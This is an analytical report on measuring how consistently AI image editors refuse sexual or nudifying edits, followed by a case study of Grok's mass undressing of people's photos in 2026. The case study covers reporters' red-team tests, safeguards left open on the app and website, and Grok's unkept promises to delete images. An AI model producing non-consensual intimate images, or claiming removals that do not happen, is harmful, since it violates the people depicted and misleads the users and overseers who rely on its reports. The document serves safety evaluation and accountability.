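The failure rate depends heavily on whether it is measured against all prompts or only the pictures shown. By the inferred counts, Sunburst blocked 172 of the 193 sexual prompts and showed 21 pictures, one of them unsafe. That is 0.5 per cent of the prompts but almost 5 per cent of the pictures users would have seen. The equivalent figures for Images 2.0 are 2 per cent and 17 per cent.

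In November 2026, Alice announced a benchmark that tested 14 image generators with 1,510 adversarial prompts. Alice reported that half of all outputs were unsafe, and that high refusal rates had hidden unsafe images. If "outputs" means finished pictures, the comparable OpenAI figure is 5 per cent, not 0.5 per cent, though the two tests used different prompts and judges.

Using the same testers for every model doesn't completely solve the problem. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two image generators safety scores out of 100, where higher is safer. They used only text prompts, so they didn't test photo editing.

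| | Standard harmful prompts | Known attacks | Regulatory compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 60.0 | 54.0 | 65.6 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 47.9 | 19.7 | 57.5 |

Google's model came first each time, so the order is fairly secure. But its lead over ByteDance's Seedream was 8 points on compliance and 34 under attack, so the two can look close or far apart depending on which score is reported. Across the other tests here, which also differ in their prompts, rules and judges, even the order of the models is unreliable.

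OpenAI also counts each prompt once in its percentages, while a user can keep trying. At 0.52 per cent per attempt, a hundred independent attempts would have about a 41 per cent chance of producing at least one unsafe picture. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and the company may ban the account first.

The rates from these tests don't measure how often violations occur in everyday use, as OpenAI warns about its own figures. None of the published percentages isolates the central case, in which a current hosted editor turns a clothed person's photo into a nude. One reason may be that the test itself can do harm. Qiwei and colleagues, who used only fictional adults, thought that testing with real people could hurt them even if they had given informed consent.

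These tests also leave out accidents, because all their prompts were meant to produce forbidden pictures. They would not have included a request like Robert Hart's, who was trying to make a greetings card when Google's editor removed his shirt in the photo.

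## How to measure whether the line is drawn consistently

An image editor draws its line consistently if it makes the same decision on edits that differ only in features irrelevant to its rule. An editor can do well on hostile prompts and still be inconsistent. For example, it might swap a raincoat for running kit in a man's photo but refuse the same edit to his sister's, and an overall failure rate would not show the difference.

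A service that refuses every request is perfectly consistent by that definition. A useful test therefore combines matched pairs, which should get the same decision, with contrast pairs, which should get different decisions.

### Pairs that should get the same decision

A tester can use the seven questions for borderline edits to write the test cases and determine the right answer to each. The tester then makes a second version of every case, changing one feature.

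| Feature that changes | Example of a pair | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | A man and a woman in raincoats, both put into running kit | Age, pose and coverage, with no bare chests |
| Skin tone | Lighter and darker versions of one portrait | Lighting, hair and apparent age |
| Body size | A slim and a heavy person, both put into the same summer dress | The body parts that the dress covers |
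| Type of clothing | A sari and an evening gown, both changed to a trouser suit | How much each garment covers |
| Wording | "Swap the coat for a blazer" and "put her in a blazer instead" | The meaning |
| Language | The same request in English and Bengali | The meaning, as a native speaker reads it |
| Art style | A nude of a colleague in oils and in watercolour, both refused | The pose and how recognisable she is |
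| App | The same photo and request in a chat app and through the developer interface | The model version and the date |

Sex needs the most care, because the rule sometimes depends on it. The EU's list includes female breasts but not male ones, so a difference in results between a topless man and a topless woman doesn't show that the model is inconsistent. Body size can also mislead a tester, because matching the pictures by area of exposed skin would mean giving the heavier person a more modest dress.

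Refusal rates can differ greatly between products that use the same image model. *OVERT* sent the same harmless prompts to OpenAI's older image model DALL-E 3 through the developer interface and through ChatGPT. The developer interface refused 7.5 per cent of the prompts that touched on an individual's privacy, and ChatGPT refused 88 per cent. A company that tests only one of its products can't assume the result holds for another.

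Comparing refusal rates in ordinary traffic would take less work than building matched pairs, but the requests may differ from group to group. If people more often request sexual edits of women, a fair filter will refuse more edits of women. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of text models, had to adjust for this kind of difference before comparing demographic groups, because some groups appeared more often in the toxic prompts than in the harmless ones, which inflated their refusal rates. Matched pairs avoid the adjustment because the request is the same in both halves. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used this design for text, changing only the group that a prompt targeted.

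### Finding two people who differ in one way

The simplest method is to generate both people from prompts that differ by one word, but the generator may change other things. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) tested software that picks out a person in a picture from a written description. Asked to find "the man" among four women of different races, the software disproportionately picked Black women. To check whether the Black women's generated faces happened to look more masculine, the researchers scored each face for masculine appearance and short hair and added the scores to their statistical model. The odds ratio fell only from 9.3 to 7.6, so the scores explained little of the bias. Someone testing a photo editor could do the same with necklines, poses and apparent age.

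*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) started with real photos and changed only the face, keeping the clothes and background the same. This can leave a woman's face on a man's body, so the paper checked its results separately for pairs where the two didn't match. The mismatch is a bigger problem for clothing edits, because the editor infers the hidden body from the visible build. The method works better for skin tone, if the hands change colour along with the face.

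A tester can also select real portraits to fill a grid. Seo and colleagues chose their 84 sitters this way, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. The grid is balanced, but each racial group contains only 12 people. Running 20 requests per photo through three editors doesn't add people, and one unusual photo affects 60 results. Seo and colleagues therefore present their figures as a diagnosis of the editors, not an estimate of how common the problem is.

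### Pairs that should get different decisions

A contrast pair is two requests that differ in one relevant feature and should get different answers. The borderline cases also include such pairs, such as replacing a sari with a trouser suit versus a bikini, or a swimwear try-on with versus without a matching selfie.

Yang and colleagues in effect built a large set of such pairs by changing only the picture. With neutral requests, Gemini allowed edits of safe pictures 13.6 percentage points more often than edits of unsafe ones, and the OpenAI model 15.7 points more often, but the picture made almost no difference when the wording was harmful.

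*OVERT* varied the text instead. Its makers took a sample of their harmless prompts and had a language model rewrite each one as a harmful version. Across models and types of content, more safety on the harmful prompts went with more refusals of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would be a perfect match). A high safety score on its own may therefore reflect general caution. To earn credit for a contrast pair, a service has to get both halves right:

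$$C = \frac{\text{contrast pairs with both decisions right}}{\text{all contrast pairs}}$$

A service that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that allows everything.

### The measures

Two rates, the violation rate $V$ and the false refusal rate $F$, apply to single edits, whether or not they belong to a pair:

$$V = \frac{\text{requests that end in a forbidden picture}}{\text{all requests in the test}} \qquad F = \frac{\text{allowed edits that the service refuses}}{\text{allowed edits requested}}$$

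Testers should calculate $V$ separately for requests meant to produce a forbidden picture and for ordinary requests. A combined figure would hide accidental exposures, such as the missing shirt in the greetings card, among the results of deliberate attacks.

For matched pairs, let $n$ be the number of pairs, $b$ the number in which the service refuses only version A, and $c$ the number in which it refuses only version B. Then

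$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

The flip rate shows how often the decision changes when it shouldn't, and the gap shows whether the changes favour one group. If a service refuses 21 edits only for women and 21 only for men, the gap is zero, but 42 people have still been refused arbitrarily.

An image editor can block a request without an explicit refusal. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Alibaba's hosted Qwen editor never openly refused anything, but it answered 11.8 per cent of the requests involving unsafe pictures with an error message. The researchers repeated failed requests three times and counted persistent errors as blocks. A service can also return a picture in which the requested change is missing or barely visible, which Seo and colleagues call soft erasure. It is best to record four outcomes: the edit as requested, a safe completion,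 a picture that ignores the request, and a refusal. If the man gets the running kit requested and the woman gets a tracksuit, the decision has flipped even though both received a picture.

Two edits can also get the same decision and still expose the people in them differently. Let $\Delta$ be the increase from upload to result in the number of bare body parts, counted from a fixed list. The difference between the two halves is

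$$D = \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

An average $D$ above zero means the editor uncovers the people in version A more. Comparing the halves also solves much of the framing problem, because if both uploads are headshots and both results are full-length, the newly visible knees cancel out.

*Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) tested four image generators with prompts for girls and young women in dresses, varying the race, and had people rate how revealing the clothes were. With two of the generators, raters found the clothes on Black subjects more revealing than those on white subjects, by up to 0.77 points on a five-point scale. Three of the four generators refused no prompts, so they would have appeared perfectly consistent if measured only by refusals.

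Exposure can be compared only in pairs where both halves produced a picture, and refusals can skew which pairs those are. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, got no picture from Google's Nano Banana 2 for 21.2 per cent of its requests, and for 44 per cent of those concerning race. For OpenAI's GPT Image 2, the overall figure was only 0.3 per cent. The two models' average scores therefore cover different sets of prompts. Testers should report how many pairs each exposure figure is based on.

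### How much of the difference is chance

A service may respond differently to an identical request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small text models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting for how much chance enters the output). At least one answer was of a different type for 18 to 28 per cent of the requests, depending on the model. This still happened for 5 to 12 per cent with the temperature at zero, which should remove nearly all the chance.

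Larsen's stability index is the share of runs that end in the most common outcome. It averaged between 0.94 and 0.97, which sounds reassuring until one sees that about a quarter of the requests had wavered. Counting the requests that ever waver has a drawback too, because the count rises with the number of runs. A measure without that drawback is the chance that two runs, picked at random, agree. If a request runs $N$ times and $n_k$ of the runs end in outcome $k$, it is

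$$A = \sum_k \frac{n_k(n_k-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

With 19 refusals and one acceptance in 20 runs, $A$ is 0.90.

Larsen tested text models, and nobody seems to have published a comparable study of photo editors. The text models were least stable on copyright, where it is unclear what counts as harm, and most stable on self-harm. If photo editors behave similarly, their decisions on swimwear will be less stable than those on outright nudity.

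Instability of this sort makes the flip rate hard to interpret. Suppose a service refuses a certain edit 60 per cent of the time for a woman and 40 per cent of the time for a man. Two runs of her edit will disagree 48 per cent of the time, and so will two runs of his. One run of each will disagree 52 per cent of the time. In general, if $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the chances of refusal,

$$\text{flips between A and B} - \text{flips between repeats} = (p_A - p_B)^2$$

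where the flips between repeats are averaged over A and B. A bias of 20 percentage points has raised the flip rate by only 4. The gap, by contrast, shows the full 20 points on average, because chance refusals fall on both sides alike. So a tester should run every edit several times, report the flip rate next to the rate for identical repeats, and look to the gap for evidence of bias.

### A worked example

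Suppose a tester has 300 matched pairs of harmless edits, each pair using a different man and woman, and runs every edit once. The counts are invented.

| | Man's edit allowed | Man's edit refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman's edit allowed** | 240 | 12 |
| **Woman's edit refused** | 30 | 18 |

The service refuses 48 of the women's edits (16 per cent) and 30 of the men's (10 per cent), a gap of 6 percentage points. The flip rate is 42 in 300, or 14 per cent.

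McNemar's test, which OpenAI used to compare its image models, considers only the 42 pairs that split. With a correction for the fact that counts come in whole numbers, the test gives

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|30-12|-1)^2}{30+12} = \frac{289}{42} \approx 6.88$$

and $p$ is about 0.009. If the service treated men and women alike, a split at least this uneven would turn up about nine times in a thousand. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 48 in 300 with 30 in 300 would give a $p$ of about 0.04, so pairing has made the same data more informative. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 10 percentage points. The bias is probably real, but it could be slight or severe.

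If the tester also tested the other seven features in the table of pairs, at least one fluke is more likely than with a single test. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by eight, which gives 0.006, and the p-value of 0.009 for sex no longer passes. That result is a finding if the tester had named sex as the main question beforehand, and otherwise a lead to follow up. OpenAI notes that it made no such adjustment for the many comparisons in its card for Images 2.5.

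The test should also be able to detect bias in an unexpected direction. An audit designed only to show unfairness to women would miss bias against men. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that editors made more unrequested changes to men than to women, and that dark-skinned men fared worst in one of its two photo collections.

Small samples cause the opposite mistake of missing a real bias. The adultification study also tested whether Meta's image generator refused requests at different rates when only the race changed. The researchers had no official access and feared that Meta would block them, so they ran some prompts as few as 15 times. The differences weren't significant, but with 15 runs each, even 10 refusals for one group against 5 for another would give a $p$ of 0.14, so the result doesn't show that the generator was fair.

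Now suppose the tester tries 300 forbidden edits and the service produces no violation. The true rate need not be zero. The highest rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing no violations satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

so, at 95 per cent confidence, the service could still fail about 1 per cent of the time. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials. If only 150 of the 300 photos showed women, the limit for women is about 2 per cent. To show a rate below one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 clean trials, and they would have to be properly independent. Thirty photos with ten requests each are not as good as 300 photos.

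### Who labels the results

Software can record whether a service returned a picture, but people have to judge whether the two halves of a pair match, whether a picture breaks the rule, and whether it does what the user asked. At least three people should label each item separately, without knowing which product made it or what the test is meant to show.

Raw agreement between raters flatters them when most items get the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

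$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Larsen had two AI models label the same answers. They agreed 89.1 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.62, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 71 per cent agreement. The choice of grader also changed the main result. One text model wavered on 32 per cent of requests by one grader's labels and 27 per cent by the other's.

With three or more raters, the tester needs a related measure, such as Fleiss' kappa. When raters disagree, the tester should record the disagreement as well as the majority vote. If careful raters split on an edit, the rule may be unclear, and it would be unfair to blame the service for that.

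Model graders are cheap enough to label everything, but their scores can be too high. Seo and colleagues had both AI models and people rate how fully each edit was carried out, on a five-point scale. For the editor that most often failed to make the requested change, the average score was 3.90 from the models and 2.97 from the people. A tester who relied on the models would have missed many soft erasures. The adultification study tried automated graders for clothing and age but found that they didn't describe the pictures accurately. It instead recruited 192 people, balanced by race and gender, and collected six ratings for each picture.

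A grader can also apply a different rule from the one under test. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark, rightly gives its grader the original picture as well as the edited one, but tells it to judge by the edited one and flag any forbidden content there. If nudity is forbidden, that grader would flag a nude photo whose owner had only changed the background, even though the EU's exposure test permits that edit.

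The most awkward problem is that the grader may have the same bias as the service. Some nudity classifiers flag women more readily than men, and a grader built on one of them could produce a false gap or obscure a real one. Human raters should therefore check a random sample from each half of the pairs, and the tester should publish the grader's error rate for each group. People have biases too, as the adultification study acknowledges, which is one reason to recruit a varied panel. *OVERT* describes a workable check of this kind on a model's labels. People reviewed 100 prompts in each category and found that more than 92 per cent of those the model had labelled harmless were in fact harmless.

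### Whose photos to use

To avoid harming real people, most researchers test for nudification on people who don't exist, as Qiwei and colleagues did for BODYBENCH. *VETO* (2026), a benchmark for tools that protect photos from editing, does the same in its 300 cases, which include defamatory and violent edits.

Using synthetic people makes the test somewhat less realistic. Those in BODYBENCH stand in full view, whereas real uploads have bad lighting, cropped limbs and a friend's arm across the chest. A service might also recognise a generated picture and treat it more leniently, though some evidence suggests otherwise. Half the pictures that Yang and colleagues used were AI-generated, and Gemini and the OpenAI model each allowed edits to the two halves at rates less than 2 percentage points apart. However, those pictures covered all sorts of subjects, not just portraits.

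People generated for these tests should look unmistakably adult. If one looks young and the model fails the test, producing the image could be a crime even though the person is invented.

Testers can use real photos of consenting adults, but volunteers are few and probably unrepresentative, and no two of them differ only in sex or skin tone. Their consent has to cover the specific images the test might create, who will see them and when the tester will delete them. Consent can also change the correct response, since the rule allows some edits if the person agrees. The tester therefore has to submit the photo as a stranger would, with no evidence of consent, and score the response based on the information available to the service.

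A sensible compromise is to use photos of volunteers for ordinary edits, such as coats, figurines and new backgrounds, and images of synthetic adults for any edit that could produce nudity. Most matched pairs involve ordinary edits.

### Tests involving children

Testers can make ordinary edits to children's photos, such as changing the background, to check whether a service leaves the clothes unchanged. But if they test whether it would produce CSAM and its safeguards fail, they will possess an illegal image.

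The European Union, in recital 13, leaves the defence for such tests to national law. A developer therefore has to look for one in each country where it tests, and the law may differ between, say, Ireland and Poland.

Britain has chosen to authorise particular testers. Under the earlier law, developers risked prosecution for creating or possessing child abuse images even in a safety test, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025). In November 2025 the government proposed a defence. Hanson (2025) extended the proposal to non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. Ministers may make regulations giving a defence to the people they authorise, according to a UK Parliament paper on the amendments. Those authorised could include AI developers and charities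 such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images, according to the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers can allow relevant organisations to possess generators of child abuse images for purposes such as testing, but there is no general exemption for testing. The Act also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply such a generator, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, though the official text still showed that offence as not in force in August 2026. The defences to the offence cover the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom, and acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer might argue that its tests prevent crime, but relying on that without authorisation would be rash.

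Developers without permission can run tests that don't require an illegal picture. They can measure how well the age check works on lawful photos of clothed children, or use a harmless stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did with children wearing glasses. Neither test gives a violation rate for CSAM, and developers shouldn't present the results as one.

### What a developer should publish

A developer that wants outsiders to believe its editor is consistent should publish the following for each major release:

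1. The written rule, the model and app versions, the settings and the test dates.
2. The number of different people in the source photos, how the tester made the pairs, and how many pairs there were for each feature. Harmless pairs should be public so that others can rerun them, with permission to do so in the terms of use.
3. All four counts for each set of matched pairs, as in the worked example, with the flip rate, the gap and its confidence interval.
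4. The flip rate for identical repeats, and the number of runs.
5. The share of contrast pairs with both decisions right.
6. Violation and false refusal rates by sex, skin tone and body size, with the counts behind them and an upper limit wherever the count is zero. Edits that undress a clothed adult need their own row, and so do edits that put one into swimwear.
7. The average change in exposure for each group, and the number of pairs in which both halves produced a picture.
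8. The number of human raters, their agreement, and the error rate of any model grader for each group.
9. Which comparisons the developer planned in advance, how it corrected for the rest, and which tests it left out for legal or ethical reasons.

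## Finding and correcting failures after release: Grok in 2026

Some failures appear only after release, and the provider has to find and fix them while people are using the product. xAI faced this in January 2026, when users had its chatbot Grok undress people in photographs on a mass scale. Outsiders could follow much of the repair because Grok posted its pictures publicly on X, the social network xAI owned.

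### An edit button on other people's photos

On 24 December 2025 Elon Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures on the platform, according to the timeline in Harrison Dupré (2026, *Live Coverage*). PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) dates the launch to 29 December. The person who posted a photo didn't have to agree to the edit and might not know about it. Anyone could ask Grok to put the woman in a picture in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly, whereas most editors require a separate step to publish a fake.

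Such requests rose sharply between 28 and 31 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) for The New York Times, reports that interest surged after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on the 31st. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that date and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many. Musk's post probably contributed to the increase, though the trend had started before it.

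X should have considered the risk before the launch. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess a new feature in advance if it could critically change the platform's risks. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one of them, X described the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

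The instructions xAI gave Grok were permissive too. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Virginia's attorney general later complained that xAI had told Grok to "assume good intent" and that "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean underage. Such an instruction prevents some false refusals, since people do call adult women girls, but it is a poor default for a tool that can change a stranger's clothes.

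### Three estimates of the scale

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed the images that the Grok account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The five other leading sites for such pictures averaged 79 an hour. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treats 79 as the five sites' combined total, which would make Grok's output about 85 times theirs.

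The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group applied that share to the estimated 4.6 million images Grok produced in those eleven days, and estimated that about three million were sexualised, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

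Sampling error changes the estimate of three million by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is based on 101 images, so with sampling error alone it could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition matters more than sampling error, because the group counted any picture of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothes such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in suggestive fluid. That includes consenting adults in ordinary bikinis and people who were already wearing bikinis in the original photo. A picture of a child can also meet this definition without meeting a legal definition of CSAM, so the data don't establish Vergnolle's claim that users generated at least 23,000 images of CSAM.

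Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41 per cent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. That is about 8,300 an hour, compared with about 11,400 in the Center's estimate. Three methods with different definitions gave estimates of similar size.

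All three estimates cover only what the Grok account posted on X. People could also make pictures privately in Grok's app and on its website, and nobody outside the company could count those.

### Complaints from the people shown

Maddie, a 23-year-old student, had posted a photo of herself and her boyfriend in a bar. On New Year's Day she found that one stranger had asked Grok to remove her boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another had asked it to put her in dental floss instead. She and her friends reported the pictures to X and heard nothing, The Star reports. When she reported a different post by one of the two strangers, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules. Her pictures were still online about a week later.

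Other people argued with Grok directly. Its replies often included an apology and a promise to delete the images, but many stayed up. Mikomi, a costume performer, posted a notice refusing consent to any edits and tried blocking the Grok account, but neither worked. She told the reporter that she couldn't leave X because she needed it for her job.

These cases, which come from interviews, show that a person could find a fake, report it promptly through the official form and get no result. They don't show what share of complaints X ignored. They also show why a chatbot shouldn't promise a removal unless the system will carry it out.

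### The paywall

X introduced its first restriction on 9 January (Conger and colleagues say the 8th), allowing only paying users to ask the Grok account for images. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in photos. One expert quoted by Fortune (2026) called the restriction "a blunt instrument". Virginia later said of the remaining images that X had "simply made that generation profitable".

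The paywall also covered only one way to reach the model. X's desktop site had an "Edit image" button on every picture, and its mobile apps offered the same tool. The Verge found that free users could still edit pictures with Grok inside X, in the Grok app and on the Grok website. Grok also produced a full nudification when The Verge requested one.

### The bikini block

On 14 January X announced two further limits. It said it had stopped the Grok account, worldwide, from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It would also block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever that was illegal, whether they used the account or the version of Grok built into X. TechSpot reported that users in Britain who made such a request now got a message that Grok couldn't generate that kind of image. The Washington Times (2026) noted that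 the announcement didn't mention the separate Grok website.

That day, Musk invited X users to test the repair, asking, "Can anyone actually break Grok image moderation?" A public challenge may reveal weaknesses, but it also encourages strangers to try them on photos of people who haven't agreed to take part.

Reporters got very different results depending on how they accessed Grok. The table combines their tests, which were mostly small and didn't all use the same requests.

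| Route | After the paywall | After the block of 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Public requests to the Grok account on X | Paying users only | Mostly ignored requests for bikinis, but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits |
| Grok's editing tools inside X | Free and still undressing people | Still worked for The Verge in Britain |
| Grok app | Free and still undressing people | Still undressed a male reporter, free of charge |
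| Grok website | Free and still undressing people | Still removed clothing for WIRED in Britain and the United States |

The leotards suggest that X had blocked certain garments rather than edits that exposed much more of the body. X could have caught such edits by comparing the result with the uploaded photo.

The fix may also have worked better for women than for men. A male reporter from The Verge got Grok to remove his clothes in photos using the app, the chatbot on X and the website, which didn't require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. Testers who used only photos of women would have missed this failure.

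Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, said in WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* that the website could produce nudity "in ways that Grok on X cannot". Some users told WIRED they could no longer make the pictures they had made before, so the limits may have varied between accounts or changed from day to day.

Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes the most systematic of these tests, which Reuters ran. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked the Grok chatbot for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the person hadn't consented, and sometimes that the person was shy or had suffered abuse. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January (82 per cent) and 29 of 43 in late January (67 per cent). The drop could be chance ($p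 \approx 0.10$), and the two sets of requests may have differed. In 17 of the 45 mid-January cases where Grok complied, the reporters had told it that they would use the picture to degrade the person.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. But a request is easier to refuse when it mentions the lack of consent, and a month earlier WIRED had used plainer wording to get bikini edits from ChatGPT and Gemini. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that Grok's safeguards were weak than that the other models' safeguards were strong.

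In June, WIRED still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some of these could have been old pictures that xAI had failed to remove, so the discovery alone doesn't show that Grok was still making new ones.

### How the company explained it

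The earliest explanation came only from Grok. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the chatbot wrote in a post on X of "lapses in safeguards" that "we" were urgently fixing.

Musk reacted on 2 January with a laughing emoji. The next day he put the responsibility on users, writing that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". When Reuters sent detailed questions after its tests, xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

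By November xAI had become SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company. The company told reporters that nonconsensual explicit images of real people had no place in Grok. It said it acted against offending accounts, notified the police, and adjusted its protections "as abusers change tactics". It has brought at least three federal lawsuits against users.

Users kept changing tactics and openly traded ways around the limits, which can explain some failures, but not why Grok put someone's sister in a bikini after a reporter had plainly said the woman hadn't given permission. Virginia says weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", meant to attract users to a lagging product. Vergnolle also thinks the company removed its guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed and edginess. The spicy preset and xAI's marketing fit that view, but motive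 is hard to prove from outside the company. Virginia's and Oregon's complaints also draw heavily on news reports, so they add little independent evidence.

### Investigations, lawsuits and bans

On 2 January, India demanded that X report within 72 hours on what it was doing about obscene content, and French prosecutors promised an investigation. Malaysia and Indonesia were the first to announce bans, by 11 January. According to Harrison Dupré's timeline, they blocked all of X, while other reports describe a ban on Grok. AsiaOne describes both bans as temporary.

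xAI's clearest legal defeat came in the Netherlands, where Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online sexual abuse, asked an Amsterdam court for an urgent order. xAI argued that it had already taken measures, but Offlimits presented a video of a nude person that it had made with Grok shortly before the hearing, according to Al Jazeera's *Dutch court bans xAI’s Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images*. On 26 March the court prohibited Grok from undressing residents of the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and prohibited X from offering Grok while it could still make illegal pictures. The companies also had to tell Offlimits in writing how they had complied, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The penalty for not complying is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, though PPC Land reports that this limit applies to each company separately. It is unclear whether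 they have had to pay any of it.

The Dutch order shows a weakness in blocking users by location. X planned to block users in countries where the edits were illegal, but the court protected the people in the photos, and a user in another country can still upload a picture of somebody from Utrecht. Offlimits (2026) argues that xAI is no longer allowed to offer the function anywhere, because Grok doesn't check where the person shown lives. This is the winning side's reading of the judgment, but it is hard to see how else xAI could be sure of obeying it.

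In Britain, the regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open. Ofcom has narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images and CSAM, and planned another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

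The EU opened its own case on 26 January. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), one question is whether X submitted the risk assessment required before it added Grok's functions. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treated the outcome as still pending. The EU's €120 million fine against X came before the Grok scandal. Cook and Chan (2026) explain in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that it concerned matters such as the blue checkmarks on accounts. X is challenging the fine in court.

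In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer-protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and accuses X of misleading the public in January about what its changes would prevent. Private cases include several by people who say Grok made naked images from their childhood photos, according to *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026). Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January over deepfakes of her, and xAI countersued, alleging that she had broken its terms of service. Such a countersuit could discourage others from complaining. The company is also fighting Minnesota's nudification law.

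SpaceX estimated in its IPO documents that legal risks connected with Grok could cost it more than €460 million, Clubic reports.

### A repair procedure for other providers

**Monitor real use.** A provider should review a random sample of finished pictures every day, from private routes as well as public ones if its terms allow it. If 41 per cent of Grok's pictures were sexualised images of women, ten random pictures would have had a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one. The apparent images of children made up about one in 200, so a sample of 600 would have had a good chance of finding one:

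$$1 - (1 - 0.00505)^{600} \approx 0.95$$

Nobody outside xAI knows whether its staff reviewed such a sample. The first restriction came nine days after Musk's bikini post. By then, newspapers and regulators had been asking about the pictures for a week.

When monitoring confirms a failure this serious, the provider should turn the feature off until it has a tested fix. Users would be unable to make some harmless edits for a few days. xAI instead kept photo editing available, and free through most of the ways to access it.

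**The provider should take reports from the people shown.** They should be able to complain without an account. Once a complaint is confirmed, the provider should remove every copy on the service and block further edits of the same photo. It should also turn each complaint into a test case. X had a reporting form, but it didn't work for Maddie. X hasn't disclosed how many such complaints it received in January or how quickly it dealt with them. The 48-hour deadline for removals under American law didn't apply until May.

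**A fix should cover every route to the model.** The simplest way to do this is to put the check next to the model, where requests from the app, the website and the social network all arrive. A developer who writes a separate check for each product can easily forget one. xAI restricted the Grok account first and left the other routes open for at least some days. Virginia says people could still make these images through the app and website after X announced its changes. SpaceXSI says it keeps adjusting its protections, but outsiders can't see which routes each adjustment covers.

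Retesting a fix across four routes, free and paid accounts, two countries, and photos of men and women takes 32 combinations, each with several garments and wordings. The tests should also include ordinary edits, such as changing a coat, because a hurried fix may block them. Reuters showed that consenting adults can do much of this testing with clothed photos of themselves. SpaceXSI says that it tests its protections. If it tested the January fix on the website before announcing it, either the test missed the failures that reporters found within a day, or it found them and the company announced the fix anyway.

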